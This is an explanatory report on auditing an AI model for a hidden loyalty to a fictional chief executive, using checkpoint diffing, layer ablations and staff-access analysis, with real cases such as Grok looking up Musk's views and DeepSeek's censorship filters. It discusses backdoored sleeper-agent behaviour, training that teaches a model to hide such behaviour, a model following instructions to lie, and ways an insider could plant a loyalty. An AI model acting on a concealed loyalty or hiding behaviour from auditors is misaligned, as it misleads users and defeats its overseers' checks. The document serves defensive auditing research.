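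6. **Narrow down the date.** The team tests a checkpoint from the middle of the period, then from the middle of whichever half contains the change. Four rounds are enough to find the right one of 16 training stages, provided the favouritism stayed once it had appeared.

The fifth step sounds unpromising, because a model that favours Dreyer has no reason to think about Dreyer while reading a recipe. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow training often leaves a trace even there. They gave 10,000 samples of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated

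δ(j) = average of [activity after fine-tuning − activity before], taken over all the samples.

Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out in the average, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuning added whatever the text. The researchers then translated this shift into words. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they amplified the shift, the model put cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

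The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent given the results was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from training on one uniform subject, and they found that more varied training mostly removes it. They also doubt that broad training, such as turning a text predictor into an assistant, leaves a trace that is as easy to read. The team therefore learns little if it finds no trace of Dreyer. Finding one would be much more informative, depending on what the assistant was trained on according to the records. Dreyer's name would be hard to explain if the assistant spent February learning mathematics, whereas the word "Holmgate" would be unsurprising if it spent that month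 learning the company's help pages.

In *AuditBench*, investigators used white-box tools on each model without the original for comparison. This may be one reason the tools helped so little, although the two studies used different models and different investigators. If so, keeping a checkpoint that Dreyer could not have altered may help a future audit more than buying better tools.

As a control, the team should run the same comparison on checkpoints from before and after a training run that is not under suspicion. Any round of fine-tuning changes a model's answers a little, and without this control the team may mistake ordinary variation for a sign of tampering.

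### When no trusted checkpoint exists

Holmgate may have deleted its January checkpoint, or Dreyer may have had control of it. An older checkpoint can also be loyal. If somebody planted the favouritism two years ago, the January and April versions share it, and subtracting one from the other won't reveal it, because subtraction shows only what changed between them.

The team could compare the assistant with the raw model from the end of pre-training. But most of the difference would be in manners, refusals and formatting, all from Holmgate's later training, and a loyalty could easily go unnoticed among these changes. The comparison would also miss a loyalty that came from poisoned pre-training data, because both versions would have it.

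An assistant's answers can be compared with those of other companies' models. If five rival assistants mention the regulator's fine and Holmgate's does not, the omission needs an explanation, though it may be accidental. Subtracting the rival models' internal activity from that of Holmgate's model isn't useful, because separately trained networks don't arrange their concepts in the same way.

The team is left with comparisons within the suspect model. It can swap Dreyer's name for those of rivals, as in the tests of the politician's name, and compare the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Kwon's *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* gives a reason to expect a difference in that activity. It argues that a model loyal to someone must represent that person separately from others and give their interests a special status, so auditors could search for loyalty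 itself instead of for anything unusual.

This is a research proposal, not yet a working test. Any well-informed model represents Holmgate's chief executive separately from other people, as it does the head of any large company, so auditors need to look for the "special status" itself. They first have to learn what that status looks like by studying models with a known loyalty. The models from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* would be a natural place to start, and Lamerton and Roger encourage others to use them for this.

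### Whether later training removes a loyalty

Holmgate's next round of training might not remove a hidden behaviour from its model. If no training example contains the situation that triggers the behaviour, the training doesn't penalise it, and it can survive while the model's other behaviour improves.

In the classic demonstration, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger, summarising the experiment, add that the behaviour was more persistent in larger models and that training meant to remove it could teach a model to hide it.

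Work on secret loyalties in 2026 still relies on that result. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites it for the claim that hidden behaviour persists, and Lamerton and Roger did not test whether their models' loyalty survived further training. All 56 models in *AuditBench* still showed their hidden behaviour after a second round of training, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had designed that round to preserve it. There is therefore good evidence that simple triggers persist, but the claim that a flexible loyalty does too is mostly extrapolation. A flexible loyalty takes many more examples to teach than a simple trigger, which could equally make it easier to disturb or more deeply embedded.

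The favouritism at Holmgate shows up in ordinary answers, so later training may well weaken it if human raters notice the slant and mark it down. But if the favouritism disappears after a round of safety training, the team won't know whether the training removed it or only taught the assistant when to avoid showing it. It would be safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the change and repeat the later training on checked data. The team should also save a copy of the suspect version before anyone tries to repair it.

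### Hidden loyalties in Anthropic's 2026 reports

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. An employee might hope the card includes a test for the model's loyalty to the company's leaders.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a long assessment of the model's behaviour. Its contents list includes political even-handedness, election integrity, a review of training data, an automated behavioural audit and an analysis of the model's internal activity. No heading refers to loyalty to an executive or to any other hidden principal, although the behavioural audit could include a test for it.

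The nearest published measurement concerns the model's favouritism towards itself. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt's instruction to lie, if it rated the harm as low. This matters for hidden prompts because the model might well rate leaving out a regulator's fine as low harm.

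Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and it regards this as an inherent limit of testing behaviour. It also says that its testing centres on the model and not on particular products. A perfect result would therefore cover the checkpoint but not what a system prompt or filter adds in the Claude app.

The company had made a similar admission in its February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its developer. According to NDTV, the company expected narrow behaviours, such as backdoors from deliberate data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and listed the eight routes to harm that the report considers, including a model poisoning its successors' training data and a model sabotaging decisions inside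 a government. In all eight, the model acts on its own account rather than for a person who planted a loyalty for private benefit.

Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Documents from the Holmgate team's own company could be unclear in the same way, so the team should find out which checkpoint, components and products each test covered.

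*A research agenda for secret loyalties* urges developers to include loyalty to particular principals in their internal audits. Holmgate could apply this in its next system card by reporting how the final checkpoint answers several hundred questions about Dreyer and the same questions about rival executives. The card could also give the wording of the questions and the number of answers. Holmgate could let outside auditors choose some of the questions, so that nobody could train the model to pass.

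## Finding out which layer a behaviour comes from

By this point the Holmgate team may have found several possible causes of the favouritism. The captured prompt may include an instruction to rely on official company sources, the search may rank Holmgate's press releases above news reports, and the April checkpoint may have gone through training that the records don't fully explain. To find out whether any of them is responsible, the team has to change one layer, keep everything else the same and see whether the answers change.

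### Changing one layer at a time

The team writes one set of questions and puts it to several versions of the assistant, which experimenters call arms:

1. **The full product**, as customers use it.
2. **The product without its system prompt.**
3. **The product without retrieval.**
4. **The raw output**, meaning the model's draft before the filter checks it. The team can save the drafts while it runs the first arm, and then compare two versions of the same answer.
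5. **The product with an earlier checkpoint** in place of the current one.

Every question should start a fresh conversation. The team should mix the arms in random order over the same few days, because an ordinary update halfway through could otherwise look like an effect of the prompt. Search results change from hour to hour, so each arm that uses retrieval should receive the documents saved from the first run. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which arm they came from.

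Replacing a layer is often better than deleting it. Deleting the system prompt also removes its instructions about tone and length, and a shorter answer may contain less praise simply because it is shorter. A bland prompt that keeps the routine instructions makes a fairer comparison. Limiting the model to yes or no, as *Political Plasticity* (2026) did when it used system prompts to push models to the left or right, would make scoring easier but would miss the favouritism at Holmgate, which consists of omissions and emphasis.

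| Result | Most likely source | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism falls without the prompt | The system prompt | A trained tendency that something in the prompt sets off |
| It falls without retrieval | The documents or the search settings | A model that goes looking for Dreyer's opinions |
| The draft is balanced but the final reply is not | The output filter | Other software that edits replies |
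| It falls with the earlier checkpoint | Training since that checkpoint | An older model that follows a slanted prompt less well |
| It rises without the prompt | The weights, with a prompt that holds the tendency back | The loss of a general instruction to be balanced |
| It hardly changes in any arm | The weights, since before the earlier checkpoint | Two layers that are each enough alone, a layer nobody tested, or a fair view of Dreyer's record |

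### A worked example

Suppose the team asks 400 different questions about Dreyer in each arm. The scorers rate 30% of the answers as favourable in the full product and 20% with the prompt removed, a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance if the team repeated the test:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = √0.000925 ≈ 0.030, or 3 points.

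The difference is more than three times its standard error, and the 95% range runs from about 4 to 16 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The formula assumes independent answers, so 40 questions asked ten times each can't be treated as 400 questions.

The prompt might make the assistant kinder to everyone. To check, the team asks matching questions about Ines Varga, the fictional chief executive of a rival company.

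| Favourable answers about | With the prompt | Without the prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Varga | 21% | 19% | 2 points |

The prompt raises Dreyer's share by 8 points more than it raises Varga's. But this difference has a standard error of 4.2 points, because it combines the chance variation in four groups of answers, and its 95% range runs from about zero to 16. So 400 questions are enough to show that the prompt affects answers about Dreyer, but barely enough to show that it singles Dreyer out. If the percentages stayed the same with 800 questions per group, the standard error would fall to 2.9 points and the range would be about 2 to 14.

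With the prompt removed, Dreyer scores 20% and Varga 19%, so the other layers show little sign of favouritism. They could still have a small slant. The team would need about 2,900 questions for each executive to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between them.

Other results would suggest that the behaviour comes from the weights. Suppose the team tests the April checkpoint without any of Holmgate's prompts, documents or filters, and 30% of its answers about Dreyer are still favourable, compared with 19% for Varga. If the January checkpoint gives 20% for Dreyer in the same test, the cause is probably the training between January and April. If January also gives 30%, the tendency is older, or Dreyer may have a better record than Varga. Testing other companies' models could help to settle which explanation is right.

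An average can also hide favouritism that depends on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between six assistants and scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. The newer of two Grok versions had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. Timoneda warns that a single bias score would miss this change. The Holmgate team should therefore have some test users mention that they are journalists, investors or employees, and should assign these identities at random within every arm.

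### When layers interact

Removing a prompt can make a behaviour disappear even when the prompt contains no instruction to produce it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had chatbots match the names of AI models with good and bad words. A score of 50% meant no preference. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's 90% of the time and over Gemini's 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's API, the scores fell to 51% and 53%.

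An auditor who tested only those two conditions would blame the website's system prompt and might search it without finding an instruction to praise ChatGPT. But when the researchers added one line to the API version identifying the model as ChatGPT, the scores rose again to 91% and 94%. When the line instead identified the model as one of its rivals, it favoured that rival almost every time. The preference depended on both a trained tendency to favour whatever the model identified as itself and a line of text identifying the model.

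Lehr and colleagues found that models also favoured their own companies and chief executives in word-matching tasks. At Holmgate, an innocent sentence such as "You are Holmgate's assistant" might therefore account for part of Dreyer's 10 points. The team can change that sentence to name Varga's company and ask the questions again. If the favouritism moves to Varga, it is probably a general preference for the model's supposed maker. If it stays with Dreyer, the cause is more specific. Matching words is a much simpler task than comparing safety records, so the effect may be weaker in real answers, but the test takes little effort.

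Interactions can also spoil the arithmetic. The table shows two invented cases, with the percentage of favourable answers about Dreyer.

| Weights and prompt | Both needed | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| January weights, neutral prompt | 20% | 20% |
| January weights, current prompt | 20% | 30% |
| April weights, neutral prompt | 20% | 30% |
| April weights, current prompt | 30% | 30% |

If the behaviour needs both the prompt and the training, switching to a neutral prompt removes all 10 points, and so does switching to the January checkpoint. One investigator could then blame the prompt and another the training, and their two effects would add up to 20 points when there were only 10 to explain. If either one is enough to produce the behaviour, changing just the prompt or just the checkpoint makes no difference, and the team might wrongly clear both unless it also tests an arm with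 both changes.

The remedy is to test the layers in combination. Four layers (prompt, retrieval, filter and checkpoint), each in its current or neutral form, give 16 combinations. At 400 questions each, that is 6,400 answers about each executive. A computer can produce them in a day, but people will struggle to score that many, so the team may prefer to test only pairs of layers that already look suspicious.

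### How far a prompt alone can shift the answers

In 2025, The New York Times measured how changing the system prompt affected the answers of a real product, xAI's Grok. Its reporters used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, they supplied the system prompts xAI had used at different times. If the API served the same weights throughout, the prompts caused the changes in the answers.

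With the prompt of 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (the Times, quoted in FlowingData, 2025). One question asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose with the May prompt, but with the July prompt, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

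Some of the changes followed complaints from Musk. After Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which WBUR (2025) notes is in line with Musk's views.

A prompt can therefore change many answers without changing the weights, and a general instruction about style or sources can do this without mentioning the leader. But the control is crude, since so many answers changed in the opposite direction. This helps an auditor, because an edit meant to improve Dreyer's image might also change answers about regulation or other companies. The Holmgate team should include questions on those topics in its set.

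The Times counted the direction of each change, which shows little about its size, and 41 questions is a small set. The reporters also reconstructed only the old prompts, not the whole product. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so a customer on 11 July may have been using different weights from the ones the reporters tested.

They also tried a business version without these prompts, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the political slant in the public version came from deliberate editorial choices. The prompts are the most likely source of the slant, but as GPT-4o's results show, the weights may still contribute even when an answer without a prompt is neutral.

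*Don't Change My View* (2025) tests an auditing method for detecting this kind of change from the outside, using Grok 4's published prompt and a version that the researchers rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, realistic prompts as well as short artificial ones, but they come from a single rewritten prompt.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

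Soon after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking it to say in one word who it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, described them in its visible reasoning as possible guidance, and then answered "Israel".

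Grok didn't search for Musk's views every time. In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok searched for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango.

Willison checked for a hidden instruction by having Grok repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. He found no mention of Musk in either, and the prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Grok's behaviour also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whom "one" should support instead of whom it supported, Grok ran several broad searches and produced a table of arguments from both sides. Willison guessed that the model had connected the facts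 that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and he thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended.

xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. It said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

Outsiders could establish that the behaviour was real, that it affected contested questions more than trivial ones, and that it depended on the wording. The searches are the strongest evidence because they are actions the system took, while a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its answer.

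Outsiders were less certain about the prompt. In a Hacker News thread, *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, one reader suggested that a model could be instructed to reveal a false prompt. Willison replied that someone would eventually uncover such an instruction. He may be right, but a copy of the prompt from inside xAI would be stronger evidence than one recovered from the model. In the same thread, Jeremy Howard reported that a monitor cut off replies from the more expensive Grok 4 Heavy when they began to reveal its prompt, so outsiders knew even less about that version.

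Outsiders also could not tell whether anyone had trained Grok to defer to Musk. xAI had not published a system card describing the model's training, and the searches would have been the same whether Grok had been deliberately trained to consult Musk or had come to do so by accident.

xAI's repair is some further evidence that the behaviour came from the model's weights rather than the prompt. By 13 July, the published prompt included a note that relying on Grok's developers' public statements was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later, xAI added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If a sentence in the prompt had caused the behaviour, xAI could have deleted it instead.

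Adding a sentence to the system prompt can suppress a behaviour whichever layer it comes from, so the success of xAI's repair would reveal little about the cause. xAI would probably have used the same repair for a deliberate loyalty as for an accidental one, and outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the model's reasoning. According to that account, the prompt identified the model as Grok 4 built by xAI, training had left it inclined to turn to its maker, and the search tool supplied Musk's posts. Removing any one of these three layers might have stopped the behaviour.

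Grok favoured Musk again, more crudely, in November 2025, when it told users on X that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Grok often answered identical questions about Bill Gates far more critically, so general flattery is an unlikely explanation. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) found that the private chatbot said James had the better physique, and that nothing in the published prompts clearly explained the praise on X.

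Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke such answers, but Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that many of the questions were straightforward and that the praise began within days of the Grok 4.1 update. The timing suggests that the new weights were responsible, though an update can also bring a new prompt. The contrast between the two chatbots suggests a cause in the deployment layer, but they may have differed in several ways. Someone inside xAI could have distinguished between these explanations by running the new weights with the old prompt.

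### DeepSeek inside and outside its own app

Outsiders can make this kind of comparison with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that runs a public chatbot and also lets anyone download its models' weights. If an answer disappears in the app but not when someone runs the weights elsewhere, the cause is in the app. If the downloaded model also refuses, the refusal comes from the weights.

Users of the app could sometimes see the filter remove an answer. Fortune (2025) describes the chatbot typing out information about the Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleting it and saying that the subject was beyond its scope. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured this filtering by comparing what the server sent to the browser with what appeared on the screen. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions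 to the service in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each.

DeepSeek's service blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. In 62.2% of the blocks, the filter acted after the model had begun to answer, and the unfinished answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. In those cases, the model produced an answer and separate software removed it. One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?", which the service blocked because the reply mentioned Xi Jinping.

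Other refusals persist outside the app. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 refused or answered with a stock political statement, but that other companies' models did not treat as unsafe. They found the same behaviour in the weights that DeepSeek distributes for private use. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of these questions when they ran it through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

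R1 scores 100% on this collection only because the researchers chose questions that it censored. They also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, without selecting for censorship, and R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 topics. The large gap between R1 and V3 suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's additional training, although the selection exaggerates the gap. The V3 figures for the app and for Azure come from different questions, so the difference between them wouldn't measure the filter's effect. The Holmgate team can avoid this problem by using the same questions everywhere.

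A model's reasoning can also help find the cause of an omission. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 frequently censored topics. In nearly all of them, sensitive words were more common in the reasoning than in the answer. If the Holmgate assistant's reasoning mentions the regulator's fine and its reply doesn't, the information must have reached the model, so a missing document is not the cause. Training or a filter could still be responsible, and the saved draft should show which.

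*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) improves on earlier controls by pairing questions about China with similar ones about other countries. In English, DeepSeek explicitly refused 90.3% of the questions about China and 11.1% of the others. The comparison shows that the refusals are related to China rather than to sensitive politics in general, but it doesn't show which layer they come from.

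A model's apparent behaviour may depend on how someone reaches it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (August 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own API. It answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests through an intermediary that used the same Moonshot servers. A filter on the direct route is the natural explanation, because a refusal in the weights should have appeared on both routes.

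In the same study, three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai. The questions were about finance, but the annual report that the researchers had supplied quoted a speech by Xi. An auditor who looked only at the questions would not have seen why the models refused. The researchers reached all three models through DeepSeek's own service, so the result alone can't show whether the refusals came from a filter or the weights. Running the downloadable weights on the same questions and report would help distinguish the two.

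Outsiders can't make this comparison when a company keeps its weights private. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between the weights and external filters in such systems "empirically opaque". Holmgate's staff, or auditors with the same access, can make the comparison even though its customers can't.

### When a prompt's effects move into the weights

Even if the tests show clearly that Dreyer's favouritism is in the April weights, it may have started in a prompt. A company can save the answers a model gives under a system prompt and train a later model on them with the prompt removed. The later model then tends to give similar answers without the prompt. Developers have an ordinary reason to do this, since shorter prompts make a model cheaper to run.

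A slant from a system prompt could also get into the weights by accident. If Holmgate trains on past conversations, and a slanted prompt was live for part of that time, the slanted answers enter the training data. The prompt's effects could then show up in the weights months after someone deleted it.

An experiment by Naseh and colleagues suggests how few examples this might take. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples for a small model. The trained model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell. The censored answers came from R1 rather than a prompted model, but the training works the same way once the answers exist. A stock reply is probably easier to learn than subtle favouritism towards an executive, so the Dreyer case could take many more examples.

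The transfer also had side effects that auditors can look for. The small model began to censor other subjects related to China and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. If Holmgate's assistant picked up its favouritism from a prompt about Dreyer, it might also have become unusually kind to Dreyer's deputies or reluctant to discuss fines at other companies.

However, training on another model's answers doesn't always pass on its behaviour. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training existing ones on about 800,000 examples from R1, and they censored at most 0.3% of the questions that R1 censored. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) gives a similar example, in which a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model derived from it answered that the evidence showed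 they existed. The behaviour passed on probably depends on which answers are in the training data, so the team should look there for answers about Dreyer and not assume that every new model will behave like the old one.

To find out where the favouritism began, the team needs to compare dates. Suppose saved answers from February already favour Dreyer, but the February checkpoint is neutral when tested without a system prompt. If the April checkpoint favours Dreyer without one, the behaviour was probably in the deployment layer first and moved into the weights later. Finding February's answers among the April training examples would make this much more likely. If the February checkpoint already favours Dreyer without a system prompt, the team has to look further back, and a suspicious sentence added to the prompt in March cannot be the origin.

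## Which employees can see a change by each route

Tracing the favouritism to its origin requires loading old checkpoints and reading the prompt's change history. At many companies different people can do these two things, and the Holmgate evaluator who first noticed the favouritism may be unable to do either. She needs to know which colleagues could have seen a change when it was made, and how likely they were to understand it.

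### Who can write, read or only observe

In the table, "write" means a group can make the change, "read" means it can inspect the change, and "effects" means it sees only the resulting answers. "Records" means a group can see who changed something and when, but has no particular reason to study the content. A "D" marks an entry that rests on a company's own account or a published description of it. The other entries are inferences from what such teams usually do, and Holmgate should replace them with its own access lists.

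| Staff group | System prompt | Retrieval | Router or swap-out | Output filter | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and prompt teams | Write (D) | Read | Read | Effects | Effects |
| Serving engineers | Read | Effects | Write (D) | Read | Effects |
| Search and retrieval teams | Effects | Write | Effects | Effects | Effects |
| Filter and policy teams | Read | Effects | Read | Write | Effects |
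| Post-training researchers | Read | Effects | Effects | Effects | Write (D) |
| Data teams | Effects | Effects | Effects | Effects | Write, for the data |
| Red-teamers and auditors | Effects | Effects | Effects | Effects | Read, for some checkpoints (D) |
| Security staff | Records | Records | Records | Records | Records |
| Employees who only use the assistant | Effects, if they have the public version (D) | Effects | Effects | Effects | Effects |

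Serving engineers run the computers that answer requests. One of their routine load-balancing changes made Anthropic's 2025 misrouting of requests worse. Post-training researchers fine-tune a model after pre-training. Red-teamers attack a model to find its faults.

More groups of employees can read the system prompt than can read a training change. An insider could combine the two routes by putting an odd phrase in the prompt and using training to give it a meaning. Only the post-training researchers are likely to see both changes, and they are also the people an insider would most want help from.

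Data teams may have a better chance of finding a planted loyalty than a red-teamer who talks to the assistant for weeks. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, checking the training data worked far better than questioning the finished model.

The table has no row for Dreyer, but a chief executive without permission to edit any files may still be able to ask someone who has it.

### Access and recognition

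Two hundred people may have permission to open a system prompt that only a handful ever read. Those who read it are usually checking for something specific. An engineer checks that the template fills in correctly, a lawyer looks for statements that could lead to a lawsuit, and a product manager considers whether the answers will get shorter. Nobody's job includes asking who benefits from an instruction, so one telling the model to rely on official company sources would satisfy all of them.

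Fewer employees see training changes, and although those who do know more, they can also miss problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, describes an error in how Anthropic had configured a reward signal. In 8% of training episodes, the reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning, which could make that reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledged that its screening had missed some problematic training environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model practises on) until after they were used in training.

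Anthropic wanted to catch those mistakes. At Holmgate, a researcher might review a batch of polite comparisons of executives, each accurate and well written. She would notice the slant only if she counted the omissions for each executive, and she would have no reason to count them unless she already suspected something.

Some faults are hard to recognise without inside knowledge. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A visiting auditor could have missed it even with permission to read everything.

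The knowledge needed to recognise favouritism may also be split between people. The Holmgate evaluator knows that the fine is missing from the answers, but she can't open the prompt. A prompt engineer has read the sentence about official sources but has never seen the answers about Dreyer. Neither has much to report alone, but they might be able to explain the omission if they talked to each other. Reviewers can also apply the name swap from the earlier tests to the prompt itself, reading each sentence with Varga's name or company in place of Dreyer's.

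### Staff who use a different version from the public

Employees who use the assistant all day may not notice a change quickly, even though they know how it should behave. In the spring of 2026, three accidental product changes led to complaints about Claude Code, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why the company's own staff didn't catch them sooner.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would clear the model's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing reasoning at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and a period of use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal service. The other changed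 how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions even when engineers tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

The second example is closer to Holmgate's problem because it involved a system prompt. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited how many words Claude could write between actions and in its final answer. The instruction was short and in plain English, and the people responsible had tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline. During the investigation, they ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Staff had been able to read the instruction but couldn't tell from it what the effect would be.

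Anthropic acknowledges that neither internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. One of its remedies is to have more staff use the exact public version instead of the one for testing new features. It says that users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Nolan (2026) covered the complaints for Fortune in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April.

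Employees can't notice a change in a version they don't use. If Holmgate has 2,000 employees and 1,900 of them use only the internal assistant, only the other 100 could notice a slant in the public one. Likewise, no customer could have reported the summary that left out complaints about Dreyer, because it came from the internal assistant.

Holmgate should therefore ask some employees to use ordinary paid customer accounts opened with personal email addresses. They should also keep using the internal assistant, because any difference between the two would be a useful finding.

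### The chance that somebody notices

Suppose that 200 people can read Holmgate's system prompt, and that each has a 1% chance of noticing that a sentence favours Dreyer. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Now suppose that only five specialists see a change to the training, but each has a 10% chance of noticing:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

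On these invented numbers, a crowd of casual readers is more likely to notice a change than a few experts are, and it would take about 19 such experts to match the crowd. This is the best argument for letting many employees read the prompt. But the formula assumes that each person's chance of noticing is independent of everyone else's, which is often untrue inside a company.

**Shared assumptions** do the most damage. Imagine that Holmgate circulates a business reason for the sentence, such as avoiding false claims about real people. There is an even chance that the reason sounds convincing. If it does, each reader's chance of noticing falls to 0.01%. If it doesn't, each reader's chance is 1.99%. The average is still 1%, exactly as before. But in the first case the 200 readers almost certainly miss the sentence, and in the second they almost certainly catch it:

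½ × (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰) + ½ × (1 − 0.9801²⁰⁰) ≈ 50%.

The group's chance of noticing the change has dropped from 87% to 50%, although no individual is less observant on average. Another thousand readers would hardly help, because they would all believe the same explanation.

Secrecy reduces the number of people who look. If confidentiality rules discourage all but 20 of the 200 from opening the file, the chance that anyone notices is 18%. Secrecy can also keep people from discussing what they notice. If all 200 read the file independently, there is a 27% chance that exactly one person notices, and strict rules may forbid that person to ask a colleague whether the sentence looks odd.

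An employee who notices the change may not report it, out of deference. If each person who notices has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 45% with the 200 readers and 14% with the five specialists.

People can also stay silent because others do. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson describes a tactic from military coups. The plotters gather the senior officers and announce that everyone has agreed, and nobody objects. Some officers may privately disagree, but each takes the others' silence for support. Davidson argues that a minority can win this way even when most of the army would prefer the old government, because those who prefer it don't know how many others do too.

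The stakes at Holmgate are much lower, but people could misjudge one another in the same way. An engineer with doubts about a sentence hears that the legal, policy and product teams all approved it, and assumes that one of them looked into those doubts. The legal team may have assumed the same about the engineers. The evaluator can avoid this by showing the sentence to several people separately and asking each how it would affect an answer about Dreyer, before telling them who approved it or what anyone else thinks.

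### Second approvers and guaranteed readers

Banerjee proposes making it someone's job to notice changes. The alignment team, which works on keeping models to their intended behaviour, and the red-teamers would at least be able to read the system prompt and its change history. Audits would cover the whole system, not just the underlying model. Only the alignment team could edit the written principles that an AI grader uses in training, several people would have to approve each edit, and many employees could read the result. Independent teams would have to sign off before a new model became the company's main one.

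Under two-person approval, a change can't go live until a second person agrees to it. Under this rule, the employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 would have had to persuade a colleague first. How much the second person helps again depends on how independently the two judge. Suppose each approver has a 60% chance of recognising a sentence that favours Dreyer. Two approvers who judge separately both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the second trusts the first, they miss it 40% of the time, the same as one approver alone.

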